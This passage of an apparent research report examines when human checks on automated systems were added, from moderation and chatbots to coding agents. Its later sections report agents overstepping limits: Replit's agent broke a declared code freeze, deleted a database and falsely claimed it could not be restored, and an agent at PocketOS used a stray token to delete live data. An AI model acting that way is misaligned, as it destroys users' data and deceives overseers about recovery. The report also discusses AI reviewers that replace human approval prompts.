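| Setting | Posts for reviewers | Wrongly removed | Wrongly left up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software removes from 0.95, people review from 0.50 | 400 | 5 | 45 |
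| Software removes from 0.80, people review from 0.50 | 300 | 35 | 45 |
| No reviewers, software removes from 0.50 | 0 | 245 | 45 |
| No reviewers, software removes from 0.95 | 0 | 5 | 205 |

Lowering the removal threshold from 0.95 to 0.80 reduces the reviewers' work by a quarter but multiplies wrongful removals by seven. Without reviewers, the platform can reduce wrongful removals only by leaving up more posts that break its rules, and vice versa.

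Human reviewers make mistakes and disagree with each other. In 2023, two of Meta's reviewers reached opposite conclusions about whether a video of a Pakistani politician's speech broke the company's rules on incitement, and Meta's experts settled the matter.

### Facebook's Trending editors

Facebook introduced Trending in 2014 to show users which topics other people were discussing. Editors wrote a short description of each topic. *Facebook changes 'Trending' feature to rely less on human editors* (Abutaleb, 2016) reports that Republican members of Congress demanded more transparency after a May 2016 news report alleged that the feature suppressed conservative news. Facebook said it had found no evidence of systematic bias, but on August 26 it automated much of the feature.

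Facebook explained in *Search FYI* that it had always hoped to automate Trending further, because hand-written summaries limited how many topics and countries it could cover, and that it was acting sooner because of the complaints. It laid off 26 contract editors and curators and left a team of engineers to oversee the algorithm. Lichterman (2016) reported that trouble began within hours. The following Monday morning, a false story about the television host Megyn Kelly was the top article about her on Facebook, and apparently stayed there for several hours, according to NDTV's *Three Days After Removing Human Editors, Facebook Is Already Trending Fake News*.

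Facebook had kept one human check, in which people confirmed that each topic was tied to a real news event, so that "#lunch" would not trend every day at noon. But an algorithm picked the article that appeared with the topic, so a reviewer could correctly approve Kelly as a topic without looking at the false story. Writing a description of the story would at least have required an editor to read it.

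This case counts as "removed before the failure." Unlike Uber when it dropped its second operator, Facebook was partly responding to complaints about the people themselves. It automated more because of an alleged failure of human judgment, and the automation then failed in a way that human judgment might have prevented.

### YouTube without its reviewers

In March 2020 YouTube began sending reviewers home to limit the spread of the coronavirus. Kastrenakes's *YouTube will rely more on AI moderation* reported that software would remove some videos that a person would normally have checked first, and that YouTube expected more mistakes. Search Engine Journal puts the review team at 10,000 people. The episode is close to a natural experiment because the pandemic, rather than confidence in the software, prompted the change.

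YouTube faced roughly the choice in the last two rows of the example. It could limit removals to what its remaining reviewers could handle, which would keep accuracy high but leave more harmful videos up, or it could let its software remove more potentially harmful videos. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that the company chose the second option, knowing that it would remove some videos that broke no rule. For violent extremism and child safety, it accepted even lower accuracy, and removals in those areas more than tripled.

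YouTube's quarterly figures for the period that followed come from Tubefilter (2020) for removals, MyJoyOnline for appeals and The Verge for reinstatements. The last column comes from a later YouTube update (Google, 2022).

| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 | Period reported in December 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million | 5.6 million |
| Appeals | 165,941 | 325,439 | about 271,000 |
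| Videos reinstated | just over 41,000 | more than 160,000 | about 29,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% | 11% |

(YouTube's own post says that removals more than doubled, but these totals give an increase of 87 percent.)

The number of appeals would have risen with the number of removals even if accuracy had stayed the same, so the success rate of appeals is better evidence of whether accuracy changed. Creators appealed just under 3 percent of removals in both quarters, but their appeals succeeded twice as often in the second quarter.

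None of these figures is the true error rate. The reinstated videos were about 1.4 percent of those removed in the second quarter, which is best read as a rough minimum, since many creators never appeal. Some reinstatements may have followed appeals from the previous quarter. The 50 percent success rate probably far overstates the error rate for all removals, because people who did nothing wrong are more likely to appeal. YouTube had also mostly stopped issuing strikes, its formal penalties, for videos that no person had reviewed, which was fairer to creators but gave them less reason to appeal.

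A bigger flaw in the experiment is that YouTube broadened the range of videos it removed at the same time as it lost its reviewers. The rise in wrongful removals reflects both changes, and the figures don't show how much each contributed. But YouTube says that in a normal quarter its reviewers clear millions of videos that its software has flagged. That is a large number compared with the 6.1 million videos it removed in early 2020, which suggests that human review was preventing many wrongful removals.

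By September 2020 YouTube was bringing more reviewers back. According to Tubefilter, YouTube's chief product officer, Neal Mohan, told the Financial Times that machines could not be as precise as people. This case is also labeled "removed before the failure," but YouTube handled the removal much better than Facebook had. It warned creators in advance and added staff to its appeals process so it could correct at least some of the mistakes it expected.

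The 11 percent success rate for appeals reported in 2022 suggests that accuracy recovered and perhaps improved. But creators were appealing nearly 5 percent of removals by then, and if the additional appeals were weaker, the success rate would have fallen even with no change in accuracy.

### Europe's rule on complaints

The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 gives users a right to complain about almost any moderation decision, from closing an account to hiding a comment. Article 20(6), as reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on these complaints and bars platforms from making them "solely on the basis of automated means." Software can still remove a post before anyone looks at it, because the rule requires human review only after a user complains.

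It is unclear how much human review the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires. Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman argue in *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that the law doesn't require a person to read every complaint. They point to its explanatory preamble, which subjects complaint-handling "systems" to human review and doesn't mention individual complaints. They also doubt that reading every complaint would help. YouTube removed 9 million videos and 1.16 billion comments in three months, and overworked reviewers with quotas tend to defer to the software. Griffin and Stallman would prefer a smaller, better-paid staff that examines representative samples of decisions and corrects the system. They would generally guarantee a human appeal only to people who lose their whole account.

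The practical argument is strong, but the textual one is less convincing, because Article 20(6) applies to "decisions" and a preamble can't override it. Sampling also doesn't help a user whose complaint isn't sampled, even if it makes the system more accurate for everybody else.

The rule addressed a known kind of failure. When the European Commission prepared the law in 2020, it knew that wrongful removals had surged while reviewers were at home. It also asked the public for evidence on the subject. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2020), a digital rights group, replied that people and software both make mistakes, but Oxera's *The impact of the Digital Services Act on business users* (2020) warned that requiring human oversight of every issue would prevent platforms from developing scalable tools such as AI. The final law is a compromise that allows automation for the first decision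 but requires people at the complaint stage. It added to an existing restriction on fully automated decisions in Europe's data protection law.

YouTube already had staff handling appeals in 2020, before Article 20(6) made the practice a legal duty. For a platform like that, the rule mainly makes the check harder to drop, which is useful because companies in this field keep dropping such checks. The Act also makes failures easier to see. Article 15, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, requires all but the smallest companies to report at least once a year how many complaints they received, how often they reversed a decision and how accurate their automated tools are.

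### Meta replaces reviewers with language models

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has chosen to go further than YouTube did in 2020. In 2025 it wrote that large language models were beginning to outperform people in some policy areas, as WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* reported. In March 2026 it announced that over the next few years it would rely less on outside vendors and deploy more advanced AI across its apps wherever the new systems consistently outperformed its current methods (Meta, 2026). People would still make the most critical decisions, such as those on appeals from users whose accounts Meta had disabled.

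In early tests, Meta's new AI systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams did and made over 60 percent fewer mistakes. They work in languages spoken by 98 percent of people online, whereas Meta previously covered about 80 languages. They can also spare people from looking at violent and abusive material all day. The co-chairs of the Oversight Board, which reviews some of Meta's moderation decisions, welcomed these possible benefits. But *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, by Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, also warned that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humor and coded language, and urged Meta to publish test results from different cultures and conflict zones.

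By June 2026, language models had replaced people for about half of Meta's review requests, and the company was aiming for 90 percent or more in some categories by the end of the year, according to Financial Times reporting cited in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026). The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* says they reached half in 2025. It also mentions expected savings of billions of dollars a year, though Meta says its reason for the change is quality.

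In Meta's tests, the models made 13 percent fewer mistakes than human reviewers and caught 10 percent more violations. These figures are averages, so the models could still do worse than people in a particular language or on political speech. The models' mistakes may also be more alike than people's, because a model that misreads a phrase in one post may misread it in every post that uses it.

This makes appeals more important, and Meta's employees say appeals have become harder. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarizes interviews by The Guardian in which staff describe teams at two-thirds or half of their former size and systems that miss nuance, especially outside English. One employee said that even users who know somebody at Meta struggle to reach a person who can help. Human rights groups have recorded a rapid rise in wrongly blocked accounts,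 according to iPress.ua's *Це справжній хаос*, another summary of the Guardian's reporting.

Meta calls claims of political bias in its enforcement baseless and says users can appeal. Both sides could be right about accuracy, because a system can make fewer mistakes overall while those that remain become harder to fix. In 2020 YouTube accepted more mistakes at the first decision and put more people on appeals, which is roughly the opposite of what Meta has done if the employees' account is accurate.

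### Wrongful restrictions during two election campaigns

In the fall of 2026, Meta's systems made several mistakes that affected politics in Brazil and the United States. Before Brazil's presidential runoff on October 25, Meta temporarily stopped President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's campaign page from running political ads. *On Eve of Vote, Brazil’s Federal Prosecution Office Demands Answers from Meta* (Martins, 2026) reports that Meta also took down the page of a media outlet behind a viral video about scandals involving Lula's opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. Lula's campaign complained to the electoral court that Meta was favoring Bolsonaro. The campaign cited, among other examples, an automatic translation that had turned "Flávio, future prisoner" into "Flávio future president."

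On October 15 Brazil's electoral court ordered Meta to treat the candidates equally or pay 500,000 reais (about $98,000) a day. Meta blamed technical errors and denied any bias. It also told the court that a person would now review any automatic restriction on a presidential campaign's ad account within two hours (Savarese, 2026, *Meta tells Brazil's electoral court it treats Lula and Flávio Bolsonaro equally*). EconoTimes' *Meta Says It Adopted Court-Ordered Two-Hour Review for Brazil Campaign Ad Accounts* (2026) says the court ordered this review, while Savarese presents it as one of the steps Meta took to comply with the broader order.

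The check was added late, and within days of the order. It covered only the ad accounts of presidential campaigns, so the outlet whose page Meta took down would not have qualified. Brazil's electoral prosecutors were not satisfied and told the court that Meta had not fully complied. They argued that the errors differed by candidate, which is hard to explain as a technical fault. Bolsonaro's campaign later said that Meta had treated it unfairly too. Lula won, and as of early November the court had not decided whether to fine the company.

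Blaming these errors on the cuts to human review, and labeling them "removed before the failure," would require evidence that people used to approve such restrictions before they took effect. Meta may well have automated some of them years earlier.

Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a national protest coalition in the United States, on October 17, during a day of action to encourage early voting. Wallace reports that Meta first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day, Meta said its security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts. The mistake may therefore have had little to do with judging content, and a more accurate content classifier might not have prevented it.

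The suspension of the No Kings account lasted about 90 minutes, at the height of the day's events, and the organizers could not get back into the account for several hours. Even if Meta had promised them the two-hour review it introduced in Brazil, a reviewer could have met that deadline after the account was visible again.

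## Limits and approvals for chatbots and AI agents

A chatbot answers within seconds, usually in private, so nobody can approve each reply the way a moderator can approve the removal of a post. After failures, chatbot makers have mostly limited or withdrawn the product, and have only sometimes added a person to the process. Confirmation steps suit AI agents better, because an agent takes fewer actions that matter and can wait for a person to approve them. Several agents already ask for approval, but in the best-documented failures the agent reached live data through a route that did not force it to wait for approval.

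### Four chatbots

Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learned from its conversations, on March 23, 2016. Users quickly got it to post racist and pro-Nazi messages, sometimes by telling it to repeat after them. Microsoft withdrew it in less than a day and said it had not prepared for this kind of coordinated attack. Withdrawal is a crude override because staff had to end every conversation to stop the bad ones. Later that year, Microsoft released Zo, a chatbot that avoided politics and religion, and this limit needs no human reviewer.

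Microsoft opened Bing Chat to a limited group of users on February 7, 2023. In long sessions its replies sometimes turned hostile or professed love for the user, and on February 16 The New York Times published a transcript in which it urged the reporter Kevin Roose to leave his wife. The next day Microsoft limited users to five exchanges per conversation and 50 per day, explaining that very long sessions could confuse the model. The cap was easy to enforce, but it also cut off long conversations that were going well, and Microsoft began raising it within days.

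On May 14, 2025, Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an employee's unauthorized change to the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation, and said the change had bypassed its existing review. It promised a stricter review, so that no employee could change the prompt alone, and a team to monitor Grok around the clock for bad answers that its software missed.

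The review is a confirmation step for xAI's employees rather than for Grok, and the monitoring is after-the-fact review. xAI had reason to strengthen the review earlier, because in February an employee had changed the prompt without approval, telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The new measures didn't prevent the next failure, on July 8, when Grok praised Hitler in public replies. xAI later said that the faulty code behind this had been active for 16 hours. A team that watches continuously should be able to stop a chatbot sooner.

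In the most serious of these cases, Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI on August 26, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him and that OpenAI's software had flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm without anyone stepping in. OpenAI denies that it caused his death.

A week after the lawsuit, OpenAI said it would send conversations that showed acute distress to models that reason longer before answering. That change is automated, but the parental controls it released on September 29 involve people. A parent who links accounts with a teenager can set quiet hours and switch off features. If the software detects signs of acute distress, a small team of trained reviewers looks at the case and decides whether to alert the parent. This review happens after the fact, and it could have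 mattered in a case where, as the parents allege, the company's records already contained the warning signs. However, it covers only teenagers who have linked their accounts, and an alert gives the parent no power over the conversation.

| Chatbot | Failure | Change | Time between them | Does the change involve a person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | Racist posts, March 2016 | Withdrawn | Less than a day | Only in the decision to withdraw it |
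| Bing Chat | Hostile replies in long sessions, February 2023 | Cap on conversation length | 1 day after the published transcript | No |
| Grok | Replies about "white genocide," May 2025 | Stricter review of prompt changes, monitoring team | 1 day until xAI announced them | Yes, employees |
| ChatGPT | A teenager's suicide, April 2025 | Parental controls and alerts | 34 days after the lawsuit, 171 after the death | Yes, parents and trained reviewers |

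The two fastest changes, Tay's withdrawal and Bing's cap, only removed or limited a service. Changes that add people take longer because a company has to hire and train them. The one-day figure for xAI covers only the time until it promised such a change.

### Replit's code freeze

In July 2025, an agent deleted the database of Replit customer Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses. Lemkin had spent nine days building an application by describing it to the agent. According to SaaStr's account, which gives his side, he had declared a freeze on changes and warned the agent eleven times in capital letters, but it kept changing code. After some database queries came back empty, the agent ran commands that deleted the records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

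The freeze existed only as text in the conversation, and SaaStr says Replit's system had no way to enforce a freeze. When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent replied that it had panicked. That reply is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation without access to what led to its earlier output.

The agent then said that it had destroyed every version of the database and that nobody could restore it. This was false, and Lemkin recovered the data by hand. SaaStr calls the statement deception, but also reports that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, which makes an ordinary error at least as likely. Either way, Lemkin nearly failed to use a working override because he had asked the agent that caused the damage whether one existed. He told Fortune that, knowing what he knew now, he would have challenged the agent's answer.

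Within 72 hours, Replit's chief executive announced separate databases, easier restoration and a planning-only mode. Separating the databases probably helped most. Replit also gave the agent access to the company's documentation so it could tell users about rollback.

None of these changes gave Lemkin the freeze he had asked for, one that the agent could not break. SaaStr said the planning mode did not do this because the agent could change code again once the user returned to building. SaaStr thought all platforms of this kind had the same gap. It recommended that agents start with minimal permissions and that any access to live data require a person's explicit authorization.

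### PocketOS, nine months later

On April 24, 2026, the date given by the AI Incident Database, another agent deleted the live data of a different company, PocketOS, which makes software that car rental businesses use to manage reservations and payments. This time the products came from three vendors. The agent was part of the code editor Cursor and ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and the database was on the hosting service Railway.

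*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS founder Jer Crane, describes an AI agent doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The agent ran into mismatched login credentials and set out to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and sent a single command to Railway's API, which lets programs control the service. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it could also be used to delete anything in the account. The volume held the live database and the backups stored with it, and deleting them took nine seconds.

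The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars, but the rental companies no longer had any record of their bookings. PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old copy while Crane helped customers reconstruct bookings from payment histories and calendars. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Railway restored everything from separate disaster backups on Sunday, 30 minutes after its chief executive, Jake Cooper, contacted Crane.

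PocketOS already had the protection that Replit had added nine months earlier, a test environment separate from the live one. The agent was working in the test environment, but the separation failed because the token worked in both. Replit's most useful fix therefore did not prevent this deletion, although following SaaStr's broader advice about minimal permissions and human authorization would have.

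Crane was angriest that Railway's API had no confirmation step, and asked for one that an agent could not complete by itself. He suggested typing the volume's name, or approval by text message or email. Typing the name would not work, because an agent can do that too. Responding to a text or email would be much harder for the agent, as long as it has no access to the phone or inbox.

### What Railway and Cursor changed

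Within four days, Railway changed its API so that deletions take effect only after 48 hours and customers can undo them until then. It did not add a confirmation step. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own account by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, says the company also delayed the deletion of backups. Railway (2026) announced the undo feature in a May 1 change notice and said it had shipped it after seeing an AI agent delete a production database, which makes the feature a well-documented case of oversight added after a failure.

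For an API, an undo is probably better than a request for approval, which would stop the deployment scripts that companies run through the same API when nobody is present. With the undo, Crane could have restored the volume himself on Friday afternoon. But somebody has to notice the deletion within two days, and the service is down until the volume is restored.

Railway had for some time offered the same 48-hour recovery window to customers who deleted a volume in its dashboard, but not through the API, which agents mostly use. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer lost live data through the same command. In *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), the customer, who had deleted the wrong volume, asked on Railway's forum whether anyone could recover it. An employee replied that API deletions were immediate and permanent, as the documentation stated, and that the recovery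 window applied only to the dashboard.

"Warned but not adopted" doesn't quite fit this case, because the post doesn't mention an AI agent and its author asked for the data back, not for a new safeguard. Still, Railway had a record of a failure of the same kind and didn't change the API until Crane's post had drawn millions of views. Publicity seems the most likely reason Railway responded differently to the two posts. Cooper told ABC News that the platform improvements Railway was discussing with Crane were already in development, so the deletion may have sped up some of this work rather than started it.

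Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's access could have been limited. Crane wrote that every Railway token was in effect all-powerful. Abdelwahab replied that Railway offers narrower tokens, limited to a single workspace or project, but conceded that the token creation process didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest path produced the broadest access. Railway said it would revisit this. It also promoted Guardrails, a product that lets administrators forbid certain actions, but the two restrictions available at the time covered public web addresses and network connections, not deletions.

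Cursor's changes are harder to establish. Leib writes that Railway's post described new guardrails that Cursor now uses, but the post is about Railway's own products. Crane notes that Cursor had advertised protection against destructive commands and recommended human approval for privileged operations. He also cites a December 2025 case in which the agent ran more commands after a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and a Cursor employee then acknowledged a critical bug. Crane doesn't say which approval setting PocketOS was using, so it is unclear from his account whether Cursor's approval prompt failed or somebody had turned it off.

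Cursor has since reduced the number of approvals. Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode* introduces a setting in which commands on an approved list run immediately and some others run in a sandbox, an isolated space where they can do little damage. A second AI model reviews the rest. It can allow the action, tell the agent to try another approach, or ask the user.

Cursor's reason is that people who see too many prompts stop reading them. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, David Gomes and McPeak report that the reviewing model blocks about 4 percent of the actions it reviews and that about 7 percent of conversations are interrupted at least once. Some corporate customers had previously seen about 40 percent of actions blocked. Cursor tested the model on 6,122 examples from its own developers' work, and on invented cases in which an agent might read secrets or touch live data. The invented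 cases resemble what happened at PocketOS, so the reviewer might well have caught it. But the published figures don't include how often the reviewer lets a dangerous action through.

### Amazon's disputed sign-off

In December 2025, part of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, went down after engineers used Kiro, the company's coding agent. The Financial Times reported early the next year that the agent had made changes without anyone intervening, that the outage lasted 13 hours, and that AWS began requiring a second person to review such changes only afterwards. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes the report.

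Amazon replied that the cause was user error. It said a misconfigured role gave an engineer too much access, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. The outage affected one service, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon called the claim of a second AWS outage entirely false, but confirmed that it had since introduced "mandatory peer review for production access."

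Amazon added a confirmation step after this failure, whoever was to blame. But The Stack pointed out that Amazon had not said who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent.

The reports about Amazon's shopping site are much weaker. In March 2026 the site had four serious failures in a week, one of which kept customers from checking out for six hours. Fortune (2026) reported that a senior vice president, Dave Treadwell, had written to staff about new safeguards, including a requirement that more senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an internal document first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents, but somebody deleted the reference before staff met to discuss the incidents. Roytburg also cites CNBC's reporting that Treadwell planned "controlled friction" for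 changes to the most critical parts of the site.

Amazon denies introducing any new approval requirement for engineers who use AI tools. It says only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, and none involved code written by AI. In that case, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon updated its guidance afterwards.

Both sides could be describing the same plan if Treadwell proposed a sign-off rule that Amazon never adopted, but that is a guess. Only the peer review that followed the December failure counts as a check Amazon added late, because the company announced it. Amazon denies the March sign-off, and the evidence for it comes from leaked plans.

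The wiki incident also shows a limit of sign-offs. A person was already between the AI tool and the website and still carried out the tool's mistake. A senior engineer relying on the same wiki might have approved it.

### Agents that asked first

Some agents got a confirmation step without a disaster prompting it. Amazon told The Stack that, by default, Kiro asks for authorization before it takes any action. OpenAI's Operator asked before significant actions from launch. Railway's own agent, which works inside the dashboard, prepares destructive changes and leaves them for the user to review. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks by default before it edits files or runs commands.

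These prompts protect only against actions that go through them. If Amazon's account is right, Kiro's default failed to prevent the December outage because of the access the engineer's role had. Railway's agent would have shown Crane the deletion before it happened, but Crane's team was using another company's agent, which called the API directly.

Vendors have also begun to let software handle approval prompts. A month before the PocketOS deletion, Anthropic's *Week 13 · March 23–27, 2026* (2026) introduced an optional "auto mode" for Claude Code. A classifier lets safe commands run and blocks destructive or suspicious ones, which it shows to the user. Anthropic's *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026* (2026) extended the mode to a cheaper subscription. Cursor went further and made its automated reviewer the default for new users. In aviation engineers' terms, both companies are moving from management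 by consent toward management by exception, but software now picks the exceptions a person sees.

Cursor's way of moving existing users to a new mode was questionable. Paul Boudreaux, in *Run mode not respected*, complained that an approval prompt had a box already ticked, and that approving one command without unticking it switched the user's whole setup to the new mode. A Cursor employee called the box an intentional nudge but accepted that it wasn't clear enough about consent, and added that risky commands still had to pass the other safeguards. Even so, a user who meant to approve a single action could give up the chance to approve most later ones.

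### Why one vendor's lesson stayed with that vendor

The three agent failures have more in common than the companies' explanations suggest. In each case, the software could do far more than the task required, and no person had to approve destructive actions. Replit's agent could reach the live database, the agent at PocketOS found a token that gave it access to the whole account, and Amazon's engineer had a role with more permissions than expected.

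Each company fixed the part it controlled. Replit could do this thoroughly because it supplied the agent, the workspace and the database. At PocketOS, no vendor could see the whole chain. Cursor didn't design Railway's tokens, Railway couldn't tell an agent's command from an ordinary script's, and neither had left the token in the file. Crane concluded that written instructions to a model are only advice, and that the service receiving the command has to enforce the rules. He is probably right about destructive commands, because the hosting company is the last one that can refuse them. But that puts the burden on companies that may not think of themselves as selling AI. Railway built its API for engineers and their scripts, and it says agents are now stretching the assumptions behind it.

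How a company describes the cause of a failure also affects who learns from it. Amazon attributes the Kiro outage to user error, which gives other makers of agents no obvious reason to change their products. Saying that an agent inherited an engineer's excess permissions would fit the facts Amazon has given just as well, and would warn everyone who sells a similar tool. There was no investigator to choose between the two descriptions. Incident reporting laws mostly don't cover deleted databases, so the public record consists of customers' complaints and companies' replies.

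Commercial pressure also discourages confirmation steps, because they slow agents down and vendors sell agents partly on how long they can work alone. Customers harmed by an agent's mistakes don't necessarily want that to change. Days after losing his database, Crane told ABC News that he was "still extremely bullish on AI" and would use it every day.

Other combinations of products have failed in the same way. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* that in July 2026 an agent running Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it. The developer had given the agent unlimited permissions, and the backups saved only part of the data.

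## How often the check came after the failure

Replit, Railway and Amazon each added a human check after an AI agent did damage. These cases show that this happens, but not how often. "How often" could mean the share of failures that lead to a change, or the share of human checks that were added only after a failure. The two shares can differ widely, because a company could add a check after every failure and still have launched nearly all its products with checks in place. Researchers have published several counts of what follows AI failures, but much less on when companies introduced their checks.

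### What follows a failure

Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *What Comes After Harm?*, examined 1,060 incidents from the AIAAIC repository, a public collection of harms and controversies involving AI and automation. They recorded what companies, regulators and others did afterwards. An incident can appear in more than one row:

| Response | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement by those responsible | 541 | 51.0% |
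| Investigation | 357 | 33.7% |
| Removal of content or product recall | 121 | 11.4% |
| Change to the AI's design or development | 112 | 10.6% |
| Change in law or policy | 79 | 7.5% |
| Product or feature discontinued | 47 | 4.4% |

Public statements, which include denials, were nearly five times as common as design changes.

Some of these responses must have involved new human checks, but the categories don't separate them. LinkedIn's revision of an algorithm that predicted names counted as a design change, though it gave people nothing to approve or review. A company that hired reviewers might not appear in the design-change row, because that row covers technical changes. A recall that tightened an attention check, like Tesla's in 2023, could count as a recall instead. So the share of failures that led to a new human check could be higher or lower than 10.6 percent.

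The coding adds more uncertainty. Xiao and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, which agreed with human coders 87 percent of the time overall and 80 percent on design changes. Errors at that rate can badly distort the count of a rare category. The test for design changes used ten positive and ten negative examples, so 80 percent means four errors. If all four were missed changes, the model finds only six in ten, and the true share is about 18 percent. If three were missed changes and one was a false alarm, the model also wrongly flags about a tenth of the incidents without a design change. Those false alarms would account for nearly all of the 112, and the true share would be about 1 percent. Twenty examples are too few to tell which is closer, so the safest reading is that reported design changes are uncommon.

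The broader totals are harder to use because the paper reports them inconsistently. Its table lists removals and recalls under "reform," but its text discusses them under "remedy." It also gives the share of incidents with any reform as 28 percent in one place and 22 percent in another. The individual rows don't have this problem.

In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) found a recall, suspension or removal in 57.5 percent of 480 incidents from the AI Incident Database, mostly in reaction to harm. By contrast, the two closest categories in Xiao and colleagues' data, removals and discontinuations, add up to less than 16 percent even if no incident appears in both.

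Part of the gap probably comes from the sample. Mumtaz and colleagues left out scams, malicious misuse and misinformation, where there is often no single product to recall. They also searched the reports for keywords, which can pick up a suspension that has nothing to do with the AI system. Databases also differ in what they count. Sidhu and colleagues point out that some definitions of an AI incident include harm that could have happened and others don't. Near misses may well lead to fewer recalls than actual harm does.

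Official explanations from companies are much rarer than public statements in general. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) studied 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, whose editors began tagging responses from developers and deployers in 2023. They had tagged 163 reports about 48 incidents, but only 5 of the reports were official, proactive responses. Most of the others recorded what victims, lawmakers or the public did, or quoted a company indirectly. Even the official responses, such as Microsoft's blog post about Tay, expressed an intention to learn without explaining what the company would do differently.

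Companies can alter a product without announcing it, so a missing response doesn't mean that nothing changed, but outsiders can't count unannounced changes. One of the more concrete responses that Richards and colleagues describe came from a public body, the Detroit police, who changed how they use facial recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit.

The largest of these collections doesn't count human checks separately either. In *When AI Fails, What Works?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) found some response to the failure in 6,893 of 9,705 news articles (71 percent). Several articles can cover one incident, and a company's denial counts as a response, so this is not the share of failures that led to a fix. None of the study's 32 labels is specifically for human checks. Larger moderation teams and professional review fall under "Training and Supportive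 Measures," together with media literacy programs and counseling for victims.

### When the checks arrived

Counting how many human checks were added after a failure requires knowing when each system launched, when it first failed and when each check appeared. Recent research on AI incidents and AI agents does not seem to contain such a count. Somebody may have calculated one for aviation, weapons, road safety or content moderation, which have their own literatures.

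Some studies address related questions. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) sorts 547 failures of coding agents by type, contributing factors and impact, but not by what developers changed afterwards. For *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, which covers the period before release, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 developers who build on existing AI models and surveyed 86. The developers were generally well aware of possible failures but often took inadequate precautions early in a project. This would help explain why checks arrive late, though it doesn't show how often they do.

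The documented cases can at least give a count. The following table has 25 checks on 15 systems:

| System | Check | Kind | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | Guidance against the automatic mode | Confirmation step | Removed before the failure |
| Patriot | Launchers kept in standby | Confirmation step | Added late |
| Patriot | Air Force authorization for each shot | Confirmation step | Added late |
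| Patriot | Weapon Safe | Confirmation step | Added late |
| Facebook Trending | Editors who wrote the topic descriptions | Confirmation step | Removed before the failure |
| YouTube | Reviewers who decided before a removal | Confirmation step | Removed before the failure |
| Grok | Stricter approval of prompt changes | Confirmation step | Added late |
| Replit | Planning mode | Confirmation step | Added late |
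| Amazon's cloud | Peer review for production access | Confirmation step | Added late |
| Operator | Approval before significant actions | Confirmation step | Present from the start |
| 737 MAX | Switches that stop MCAS | Override | Present from the start |
| 737 MAX | Limit that lets pilots overpower MCAS | Override | Added late |
| Cruise | Safety drivers | Override | Removed before the failure |
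| Railway | 48-hour undo for deletions through the API | Override | Added late |
| Operator | User can take control of the browser | Override | Present from the start |
| Tesla Autopilot | Cabin camera | Attention check | Warned but not adopted |
| Tesla Autopilot | Stricter monitoring in the 2023 recall | Attention check | Added late |
| Uber's test cars | Second operator | Attention check | Removed before the failure |
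| Uber's test cars | Live monitoring of operators | Attention check | Added late |
| Operator | Watch mode | Attention check | Present from the start |
| US aviation | Confidential reporting system | After-the-fact review | Added late |
| Meta | Two-hour review for Brazilian campaigns | After-the-fact review | Added late |
| Grok | Monitoring team | After-the-fact review | Added late |
| ChatGPT | Reviewers who can alert parents | After-the-fact review | Added late |
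| Operator | Human review of how people use it | After-the-fact review | Present from the start |

The labels add up as follows:

| Label | Confirmation steps | All human checks |
|---|---|---|
| Added late | 6 | 14 |
| Warned but not adopted | 0 | 1 |
| Removed before the failure | 3 | 5 |
| Present from the start | 1 | 5 |
| Added after somebody else's failure | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 25 |

Six of the ten confirmation steps came after a failure, as did 15 of all 25 checks if Tesla's camera is included. These cases were chosen for the report, so the 60 percent share is not an estimate of the rate among human checks in general.

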